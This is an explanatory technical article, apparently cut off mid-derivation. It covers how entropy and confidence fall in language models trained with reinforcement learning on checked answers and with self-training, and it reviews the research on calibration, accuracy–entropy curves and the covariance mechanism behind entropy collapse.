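# Falling entropy and rising confidence in language models trained by reinforcement learning and self-training

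## Entropy, confidence and the training loops in which they are measured

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next token from those probabilities. When developers train a model on its own output, the probabilities tend to concentrate on fewer and fewer tokens. This happens both in reinforcement learning, where a reward makes some of the model's sampled responses more likely and others less likely, and in self-training, where developers fine-tune the model on text it generated. Accuracy sometimes rises too, but not always. Researchers track the change using entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives.

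### Entropy of tokens, responses and answers

Write $p(v \mid s)$ for the probability of token $v$ after the text $s$. The next-token entropy at that point is

$$H(s) = -\sum_v p(v \mid s)\,\ln p(v \mid s).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their terms, −p ln p, are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. Equal probabilities would give the maximum for three tokens, which is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If training moves the probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy drops to 0.11 nats.

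Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model that acts, the policy, and policy entropy is the average of $H(s)$ over the tokens of the responses the model generates. For a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to a prompt $q$, with $L$ tokens in all, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, estimate it as

$$\mathcal{H} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} H(q, o_{i,<t})\right],$$

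where $o_{i,<t}$ is the part of response $i$ before token $t$. Entropy collapse is a large fall of this average during training, often to near zero.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured an average entropy of 0.293 nats per token in short factual answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Most of that entropy came from about a quarter of the token positions. At the other 73%, the most likely token already had a probability of at least 0.95.

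Papers also use the name "policy entropy" for a different quantity, the entropy of whole responses. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two. Whole-response entropy treats each complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single outcome:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln \pi(y \mid x),$$

with $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model writes exactly $y$. It adds up the uncertainty along the response where policy entropy averages it. If every response ran to 500 tokens at an average of 0.3 nats, the whole-response entropy would be 150 nats. Halve the length and it halves too, while the token average stays put.

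Final-answer entropy measures how much a model's final answers vary, regardless of the reasoning that led to them. If 15 of 20 sampled responses to a maths problem end in one answer and 5 in another, the entropy is 0.56 nats. If all 20 end in 42, it is zero, even if every derivation is different. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that some models had higher average token entropy but lower final-answer entropy after reinforcement learning.

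### Confidence and how to judge it

Researchers measure confidence in one of three ways. Token-probability confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice question. Agreement confidence is the share of sampled responses that reach the same answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. These measures can differ on the same question. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.99 to "B" after reasoning to that answer, reach B in only 12 of 20 samples, and write that it is 80% sure.

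Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Take 100 answers, each with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right. The model is overconfident by 0.2. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a whole test. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and weights it by the group's size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

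If another 100 answers have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 of them are right, the gap between their confidence and accuracy is zero, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 0.1.

Discrimination is a separate property, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The 100 answers at 0.9 all tie, so their AUROC is 0.5. If every confidence is lowered to 0.7, the ECE falls to zero but the AUROC stays at 0.5. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is still useless for finding the 30 mistakes.

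Temperature is the dial that moves confidence up or down across the board. Before a model has probabilities it has raw scores, called logits. Dividing every logit $z_v$ by a temperature $T$ gives

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

Values of $T$ below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Developers adjust $T$ when they sample text and also after training to correct overconfidence. Sumit and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, before any self-training, on 600 multiple-choice questions and measured a mean token-probability confidence of 0.963, an accuracy of 0.573 and an ECE of 0.391. A fitted temperature of about 10.5 cut the ECE to 0.074 on questions held out from the fitting. Rescaling generally cannot improve how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which the study measured as an AUROC of 0.711. When a model is this overconfident, anything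 that lowers its confidence also lowers the ECE, whether or not that confidence has become more trustworthy.

### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a coding task with tests. A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which was introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a trained reward model. RLVR replaces that model with the program's check and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

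Each training step begins with sampling. The model writes a group of rollouts, complete responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, while Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used 8 for each of 512 prompts. The checker then gives each rollout a reward $R_i$, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm turns rewards into advantages:

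$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, including the tokens of any mistake that a correct rollout later recovered from. If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Cui and colleagues filtered out such prompts.

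The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, within a limit. Let $r$ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

a form it inherits from an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that the model sampled at probability 0.10 in a right rollout can climb to 0.12 before its gradient vanishes. In a wrong rollout the gradient vanishes below 0.08. This is clipping, and it has side effects on entropy that depend on where the two limits sit. It acts only when several updates reuse one batch of rollouts. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely available implementation, gives one update per batch as the default, and there the clipped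 formula reduces to the plain one. Some recipes also add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting point. *DeepSeekMath* weighted that penalty at 0.04; the Hugging Face default is zero.

Researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, because single-try success can miss some effects of such training. If one sample succeeds with probability $s$ and the samples are independent, pass@k is $1-(1-s)^k$. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. If training removes this rare success, pass@1 on that problem falls by only 5 percentage points, while pass@64 falls from 96% to zero.

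### Self-training without outside answers

Self-training uses no checker. In each round, the model generates responses to a pool of prompts, developers may select or score them without consulting known answers, and the model trains on the result. The new model then starts the next round. Sumit and colleagues studied a very simple version, in which Qwen3-1.7B answers 3,000 factual questions, trains on all its answers, right or wrong, and repeats this for five rounds. In one variant, it trains only on the half of its answers in which it has more confidence.

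Other designs keep the machinery of reinforcement learning but replace the verifiable reward with an intrinsic one, computed from the model's own certainty or from agreement among its answers. The danger is that the GRPO arithmetic works the same way even when this reward favors wrong answers. In the earlier example of eight rollouts with two right answers, if the other six share the same wrong answer, a reward for agreeing with the majority gives each wrong rollout an advantage of +0.58 and each right one −1.73. An outside check would have given each right rollout +1.73.

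### What practitioners fear, and when a fall is healthy

In reinforcement learning, the concern is that falling entropy reduces exploration. The algorithm can reinforce only what the model samples, so a response that has stopped appearing can no longer earn a reward. Hao and colleagues describe a second harm, specific to group methods, in which rollouts grow so alike that their advantages no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones, and training stalls. Falling entropy may also cause further decline, because rewarding successful responses concentrates the distribution on them and leaves fewer alternatives to sample. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, follows a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. Because this is a single run, it illustrates the feedback loop but is only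 weak evidence for it.

The concern with self-training is that it reinforces a model's errors. The model trains on its own confident mistakes, and nothing in the loop marks them as mistakes. The model may become more confident in its wrong answers while its accuracy stays the same, and an accuracy benchmark would not detect this change.

But a model that learns the answer should become more confident in it. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) describe sharpening around correct actions as natural because it directly raises the expected reward. They reserve "collapse" for narrowing that goes too far and neglects other correct solutions. This often improves pass@1 at the expense of pass@k. Yu and colleagues likewise count shifting probability from failed to successful responses as learning.

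A fall in entropy does not show whether a model's answers are becoming more accurate. If a model is split evenly between a right and a wrong answer, its answer entropy is 0.69 nats, and moving to 95% on either one lowers it to 0.20 nats. During reinforcement learning, the reward can help distinguish the two cases. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, diagnoses collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy comes with a plateau in reward. This check is not available on prompts without known answers, because they have no reward curve.

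### What moves the number while the model stays the same

Sampling temperature affects measured entropy more than any other nuisance factor. With identical logits, the three-token example above has an entropy of 0.35 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.80 at temperature 1 and 1.02 at temperature 2. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), training runs from the same starting model began at about 0.15, 0.26 and 0.4 nats because they sampled at temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0 respectively. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that one trained model had an output entropy of 0.22 at temperature 0.6 and 0.47 at 0.9 on a set of competition problems.

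In a comparison between training methods, a model can therefore look more exploratory only because it was sampled at a higher temperature. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) had this problem because its method samples some rollouts at higher temperatures, and its entropy curves used each run's own temperature. The paper therefore reran the baseline at a higher temperature too. On one of two puzzle games, the baseline reached a similar entropy, but only when every rollout was sampled at a temperature about 60% above the new method's average. Measured entropy also depends on where the probabilities come from. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), sampling software such as vLLM typically returns log-probabilities from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1, regardless of the temperature used to sample the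 token.

Measured entropy also depends on which tokens are counted and how they are averaged. Hao and colleagues pool all tokens in a group, which gives long responses more weight. Cui and colleagues average within each response first and then across prompts, as does *No Free Lunch* (2025), a paper on training from internal feedback. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.2 nats and another has 900 at 0.6. Pooling gives 0.56 nats, while averaging by response gives 0.40. If a model's uncertain responses grew longer but each response's entropy stayed the same, measured entropy would rise under pooling and stay flat under averaging by response. The code must also exclude the prompt, which the model did not write. The routine printed in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) masks prompt tokens before dividing by the response's length. Hugging Face offers a setting that drops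 responses cut off at the length limit, and its logged entropy then excludes their tokens. If those responses are more uncertain than the rest, turning on the setting lowers the logged entropy even when the model has not changed.

Most training systems hold two copies of the model. One program, such as vLLM or SGLang, samples the rollouts quickly, and another, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs produce different probabilities because they differ in their low-level routines, the order of their additions and their numerical precision, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the log-probabilities differed little on average, but by about 1.0 on a few tokens, which is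 a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one example, the sampling copy continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training copy's top choice was a colon and a line break.

Timing and truncation add to the gap. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that when sampling and training run in parallel, the sampler keeps old weights until the next synchronisation. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest, so the distribution that produced the text may also differ from the one the software reports. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.95 kept only 81% of the starting model's entropy.

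## How entropy and accuracy move together during reinforcement learning

In a typical run of reinforcement learning with checked answers, entropy falls fastest and accuracy rises fastest in the first few hundred steps. Cui and colleagues documented this pattern in 11 base models (pretrained but not tuned further) with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models, which came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath), on maths or coding problems, with no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, those shares had reached 94% and 93%.

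Hao and colleagues found that entropy under GRPO falls smoothly from step to step, and that its curve differs between maths training sets. Within a single run, though, entropy fell along nearly the same curve on four different maths test sets, so monitoring one set of maths prompts seems to be enough to see the trend on the others.

### A curve that links the two

Cui and colleagues plotted accuracy on validation problems, $R$, against policy entropy on training prompts, $\mathcal{H}$. One curve with two coefficients described every run:

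$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b.$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how much accuracy the model gains for the entropy it loses, and $b$ sets the height of the curve. At zero entropy $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ equals 1, so accuracy cannot exceed $b - a$. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.7, accuracy is 34% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 48% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. Further training can therefore raise the accuracy of a model at 0.1 nats by at most 2 percentage points.

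Cui and colleagues found the same curve when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with two alternatives that calculate advantages differently, and they concluded that $a$ and $b$ reflect the model and its training data rather than the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, which would let a developer estimate a large model's accuracy ceiling from runs on smaller ones.

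They also used the curve to forecast accuracy, fitting $a$ and $b$ to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicting the next 200. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. For the final step alone, it was 0.5 points in maths and 1.9 in coding.

These errors are small, but entropy is the formula's only input, so predicting accuracy at step 150 requires the entropy at step 150. Data from the early steps alone can predict only the accuracy ceiling. The formula is useful because measuring entropy requires no answer key. Once a developer has fitted the coefficients on labelled problems, they can estimate accuracy from entropy, but only as long as the run keeps following the fitted curve.

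A close fit is also weak evidence that entropy drives accuracy. Both change quickly at first and slowly later, at almost the same points in training. Any other quantity that changes this way, such as the distance of the weights from their starting values, would probably fit well too. Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with training data that the model had not generated itself. They also fitted the relationship to runs without any intervention to keep entropy up.

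### Entropy over the whole run

Cui and colleagues' curve shows accuracy rising as entropy falls within a single run. Petrenko and colleagues compare different runs and report that those with more entropy end up more accurate. The two findings are compatible. A model that loses entropy slowly still becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain, but it may keep finding new solutions for longer and so reach a higher final accuracy.

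Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters in two settings. The first was AppWorld, a benchmark for tool-using agents in which the model writes Python code to operate apps, and tests check whether it completed the task. The second was competition maths, with problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as the test. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. Those trained with RLOO, which uses each batch of rollouts for a single update, lost considerably less.

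In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, final entropy correlated with accuracy, but cumulative entropy, the sum of the average token entropy at each step so far, was more informative. For example, if two 100-step runs both start at 0.5 nats and end at 0.05, but one drops after step 10 and the other after step 90, their cumulative entropies are 9.5 and 45.5. In the experiments, runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well, while runs with low entropy throughout did worse.

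This correlation is partly automatic, because entropy is never negative, so its running total can only grow during training, and accuracy usually grows too. A plot that pools early and late checkpoints would therefore show a positive correlation even if entropy had no effect. Comparing runs of similar length is more informative, and the results of that comparison depend on the task. The table gives Petrenko and colleagues' averages over three runs of the 32-billion-parameter model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, while ADAPO and REPO-R are the team's methods for steering entropy back towards its starting value.

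| Algorithm | AppWorld accuracy (harder test) | Entropy change | AIME 2024 accuracy | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 61% | −36% | 53% | +28% |
| GRPO | 46% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| REPO-R | 54% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| ADAPO | 58% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
| DAPO | 52% | +298% | 43% | +519% |

The entropy changes are measured from the start of training to each run's best checkpoint, which is why GRPO's entropy falls by less than 90% here. On AppWorld, GRPO lost the most entropy and scored lowest, as the exploration argument would suggest, but RLOO lost more than a third of its entropy and scored highest. On AIME, the more entropy an algorithm had gained, the worse it scored. Petrenko and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is weaker on AIME. They suspect that the Qwen3 developers had already heavily optimised these models for such problems, leaving little to discover, whereas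 AppWorld requires real exploration.

Algorithms also differ in ways other than their effect on entropy, so comparing them doesn't isolate that effect. REPO-R allows a cleaner comparison because it is GRPO with entropy control added. On the harder AppWorld test, adding entropy control raised accuracy from 46% to 54% in the larger model and from 21% to 25% in the smaller one. On AIME 2024, it made no difference to the smaller model and lowered the larger one's accuracy by 2 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

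The starting model also matters. When the older Qwen2.5-32B was trained on AppWorld, entropy collapsed with RLOO but not with a close relative of GRPO. Their average scores on the harder test were still similar, at 47% and 50%.

### Learning a second task

If low entropy leaves a model unable to explore, the damage should show most clearly when the model has to learn something new. Petrenko and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on either maths or AppWorld, then training the best checkpoint on the other. They did three runs for each algorithm.

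Whichever task came first, the GRPO model did markedly worse on its second task than the models trained with DAPO and REPO-R. Its entropy was also much lower when it switched tasks. At their best maths checkpoints, GRPO runs had on average lost 47% of their starting entropy, while DAPO and REPO-R runs had gained 158% and 91%. All three methods scored between 43% and 45% on AIME 2024 at those checkpoints, so a developer could not have predicted the problem from that benchmark alone.

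This is the study's best evidence that low entropy does harm that doesn't show up in accuracy. However, each model's second stage used the same algorithm as its first, so some of the second-stage gap may come from GRPO itself rather than from the entropy of the checkpoint it started with. GRPO is weaker on AppWorld even when it starts from the original model, scoring 46% on the standard test against 51% for DAPO. Training all three checkpoints with one algorithm in the second stage would separate the two effects.

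### Does entropy cause accuracy?

Learning makes a model more certain, so entropy and accuracy could be correlated even if entropy had no effect on accuracy. To test for such an effect, researchers have to change entropy deliberately and measure how accuracy changes.

Cui and colleagues also tested a method that restrains updates on the small share of tokens that lower entropy most. It kept entropy at more than ten times the level where plain GRPO plateaued. Compared with plain GRPO, it raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. The original curve predicts lower accuracy at such high entropy. The curve therefore describes training without intervention, and $b - a$ is not a fixed limit for a given model and dataset.

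Results from longer training runs support this. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 400,000 samples. With plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 9.9% after 100,000 samples and 9.4% after 400,000. When they slowly lowered entropy by choosing which rollouts entered each update, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 16.2% over the same period. Two other methods that preserve entropy also kept improving, reaching 13.6% and 15.0%. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps and learning stagnated, while a run with controlled entropy stayed stable and scored higher on average.

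However, more entropy is not always better. When Li and colleagues held entropy at a constant 0.5 nats, training became unstable after 200,000 samples and accuracy dropped. Their method relied on wrong rollouts to push entropy back up, and a model produces fewer of these as it improves. The best schedule they tried lowered entropy steadily from above 0.6 nats to below 0.2, a much slower decline than GRPO produces by default.

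Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization*, came closest to testing how accuracy changes with the level of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times, holding entropy near a different target each time, and averaged accuracy over seven maths benchmarks. Plain GRPO scored 58.0%. Targets of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 nats gave 58.8%, 61.0%, 61.4% and 58.0%, so accuracy rose with entropy up to the 0.75 target and then fell.

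The method raises entropy by adding correct rollouts sampled at a higher temperature, and those extra examples might have helped by themselves. In a control run that added the same kind of rollouts at the ordinary temperature, entropy collapsed and the score was 56.9%, below plain GRPO, which suggests that extra examples alone don't explain the gain. But high-temperature sampling also finds rarer correct solutions, which could help regardless of entropy. The size of the effect is uncertain, because more than half of the best run's advantage over GRPO came from a single benchmark of 30 problems, where it solved 15 and GRPO solved 11. The same benchmark accounts for most of the drop at 1.00 nats.

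Other interventions raised entropy without improving accuracy. Cui and colleagues stabilised entropy with a standard entropy bonus, which did not improve accuracy, and with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which lowered accuracy. Across their experiments, they saw no relationship between the level at which they held entropy and the model's performance.

Accuracy can also change while entropy does not. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared batches of 768 and 2,048 and measured nearly identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch gave much better results throughout. A single curve relating accuracy to entropy cannot fit both runs, so the curve's coefficients must depend on more than the model and the data. Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives and found that ranking them by entropy did not consistently match ranking them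 by accuracy.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded rollouts at random, which removed the usual link between reward and learning. Without clipping, entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose and accuracy often improved, whereas with clipping, entropy fell and accuracy sometimes declined. They conclude that there is no deterministic causal relationship between entropy and accuracy.

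A likely reason for the mixed results is that average entropy doesn't show where the uncertainty lies. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B by adjusting the updates from correct and incorrect rollouts separately. Raising entropy through the correct rollouts went with higher accuracy and fewer problems that the model never solved. Lowering entropy through the incorrect rollouts also improved accuracy. A uniform bonus raised entropy without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

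## Why policy-gradient updates lower entropy

Each update in reinforcement learning raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. Raising the logit of an already likely token concentrates the distribution, as does lowering the logit of a rare one. The opposite changes spread it out. Entropy therefore falls when updates mostly favor tokens that were already likely.

### The change at one token

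Let $p_a$ be the probability of token $a$ at some point in a response, and $\Delta z_a$ a small change in its logit. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

$$\Delta p_a \approx p_a\Bigl(\Delta z_a - \sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b\Bigr).$$

Entropy is $-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, so small changes in the probabilities alter it by $-\sum_a (\ln p_a + 1)\,\Delta p_a$. The changes in probability sum to zero, so the 1 drops out. Substituting the first formula gives

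$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a\Bigl(\Delta z_a - \sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b\Bigr) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p}\bigl(\ln p_a,\ \Delta z_a\bigr).$$

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of rare ones. Cui and colleagues based their explanation of entropy collapse on this result, which they adapted from a derivation by Jiacai Liu.

The distribution over the three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.80 nats. The table shows the entropy after a single logit changes by 0.5.

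| Token changed | Logit raised by 0.5 | Logit lowered by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest (0.7) | 0.64 nats | 0.94 nats |
| Rarest (0.1) | 0.88 nats | 0.73 nats |

The covariance formula predicts all four values to within 0.02 nats, even though these steps are far larger than a real training update.

A positive advantage raises the logit of a sampled token and a negative one lowers it, so the table also covers the four cases in training. Entropy falls when a likely token appears in a correct rollout or a rare token appears in an incorrect one. It rises when a rare token appears in a correct rollout or a likely token appears in an incorrect one. Hao and colleagues describe entropy collapse as a state in which the two cases that lower entropy consistently outweigh the two that raise it.

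The boundary between "likely" and "rare" tokens depends on the entropy at that position. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising a single logit lowers entropy if the token's probability exceeds $e^{-H}$ and raises it otherwise. In the example, this threshold is 0.45, so the token with probability 0.2 counts as rare. Where entropy is only 0.05 nats, the threshold is 0.95, and every token except the top one counts as rare.

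Wang and colleagues tested the rule by training on only some of the tokens. In correct rollouts, training on only the above-threshold tokens lowered entropy, and training on only the below-threshold tokens raised it. In incorrect rollouts, both effects reversed. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) similarly divided tokens into four groups, based on whether their probability was above 0.7 or at most 0.3 and whether it was rising or falling. Two of the groups lowered entropy and two raised it.

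### Why the covariance is usually positive

The next step is to connect logits to rewards. When the model samples a token with a positive advantage, the update raises that token's logit and lowers all the others. Averaged over the tokens the model could sample, the change under a plain policy gradient is

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,p_a A_a,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_a$ is the advantage of choosing token $a$ at this point. Substituting this into the covariance formula gives

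$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p}\bigl(\ln p_a,\ p_a A_a\bigr).$$

The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient, which takes more computation and removes the factor $p_a$ from the logit change. Entropy falls under either method when likely tokens tend to have high advantages.

Suppose the most likely token in the three-token example leads to a right answer 60% of the time, and each of the other two does so 40% of the time. The average success rate is 54%, so the advantages, before any rescaling, are +0.06, −0.14 and −0.14. The covariance is then +0.020, and entropy falls. If the success rates were reversed, with 40% for the most likely token and 60% for the others, the covariance would be −0.020 and entropy would rise.

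A pretrained model has learned roughly which steps work, so its likely tokens are better on average than its rare ones. Rewarding success therefore tends to make the likely tokens even more likely. Petrenko and colleagues point out that this lowers entropy even when each batch of rollouts is used for only one update. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage was higher on prompts the model usually solved and lower on harder ones, where a token's probability is a weaker predictor of whether it will lead to a right answer.

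Policy-gradient updates can instead raise entropy when most rollouts fail. *R³L* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning where a model reflects on failed attempts and retries, argues that updates then mainly lower the probability of likely but wrong tokens. With too few successful rollouts to favor an alternative, that probability spreads across the vocabulary. Entropy rises while reward stagnates, so rising entropy can mean that the model is losing useful structure rather than exploring.

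Likely tokens also appear more often in the rollouts, but this alone does not lower entropy. If every sampled token gets the same positive advantage, giving an update of size $\alpha$, then in the three-token example the update lowers entropy by $0.14\alpha$ when the sampled token has probability 0.7, and raises it by $0.33\alpha$ or $0.32\alpha$ when the token has probability 0.2 or 0.1. Because the model samples the likeliest token 70% of the time, these effects cancel exactly on average. Wang and colleagues proved that this cancellation holds generally, to first order, when the model trains on its own current samples. In their training batches, the average effect before multiplying by the advantage was also close to zero.

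To first order, entropy therefore changes only because advantages depend on which token the model chose. Wang and colleagues tracked this dependence during training and found that the values that lower entropy were larger than those that raise it. They suggest that the model tends to reach right answers through "safe" responses that already have high probability, while its more exploratory responses fail more often.

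### How well the theory matches measurements

Cui and colleagues tested the relationship by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using each batch once. They treated each whole response as a single action, divided its log-probability by its length, and calculated the covariance within each group of rollouts. The covariance was large at first, when entropy fell quickly, and settled at a lower level as the fall slowed. It stayed positive throughout, as it must if entropy keeps falling.

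The paper describes the match as exact, but its evidence is two curves of similar shape, with no correlation coefficient. As with entropy and accuracy, a similar shape alone proves little. The result supports the predicted direction more strongly than it supports the formula's precision.

Cui and colleagues' estimate was a poor predictor of entropy changes at individual tokens. Hao and colleagues compared it with the measured change at each position in three models and found rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.08. They attribute this to the method's assumption that entropy is the same across the prompts in a batch. Their own estimator uses the entropy at each position, the token's probability, its advantage and whether clipping blocks the update. Its rank correlations were between 0.61 and 0.72. The theory is therefore useful for single tokens only when it uses these local quantities, and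 even then much of the variation remains unexplained.

The average covariance is also small because large positive and negative values nearly cancel. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average of 0.003 over all tokens. The half of the tokens with the highest values averaged 0.152, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146. The highest 0.02% averaged 5.65. Entropy declines steadily because the positive values slightly outweigh the negative ones, which helps explain why Clip-Cov and KL-Cov can change the whole entropy curve by intervening on very few tokens.

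### Tokens with positive advantages

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of right and wrong rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, once leaving out tokens with negative advantages and once leaving out tokens with positive advantages. Entropy started at about 0.37 nats. It fell to 0.015 without negative advantages, close to the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch, and rose to 0.884 without positive advantages. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own version of the experiment.

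In another run, Jin and colleagues randomly removed the gradient from a small share of positive-advantage tokens, which left entropy at 0.058, about three times the level under ordinary GRPO. They conclude that positive-advantage tokens are the main cause of entropy collapse.

High entropy did not make the model more accurate on the first try. Across five maths benchmarks, average single-try accuracy was 42.7% with only negative advantages and 42.3% with only positive ones, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. Training only on negative advantages did preserve more alternative solutions. Its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries, was 73.5%, compared with 67.7% for training only on positive advantages and 71.3% for ordinary GRPO.

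Jin and colleagues explain the effect of positive advantages on entropy by how often the model samples each token. The model samples likely tokens most often, so positive advantages mostly raise the probability of tokens that are already likely. This explanation is incomplete because unlikely tokens, though sampled less often, have larger effects that offset those of likely tokens, which is the cancellation that Wang and colleagues proved.

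The first-order theory gives little reason to expect such different results from the two runs. Raising the log-probability of every possible rollout by the same amount has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. For a given prompt, raising only the right rollouts therefore pushes the model in the same average direction as lowering only the wrong ones. The two runs should differ mainly in speed and in how much weight they give to easy and hard prompts. The large gap in entropy probably comes from effects that this average leaves out, such as repeated updates on the same rollouts, clipping, and parameters shared between contexts. The experiments are good evidence that positive advantages matter, but the reason is still uncertain.

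### Concentration in the objective itself

Other researchers look for the cause in what training maximises. Many recipes maximise expected reward minus the penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, derives the distribution over responses $y$ that maximises this objective:

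$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

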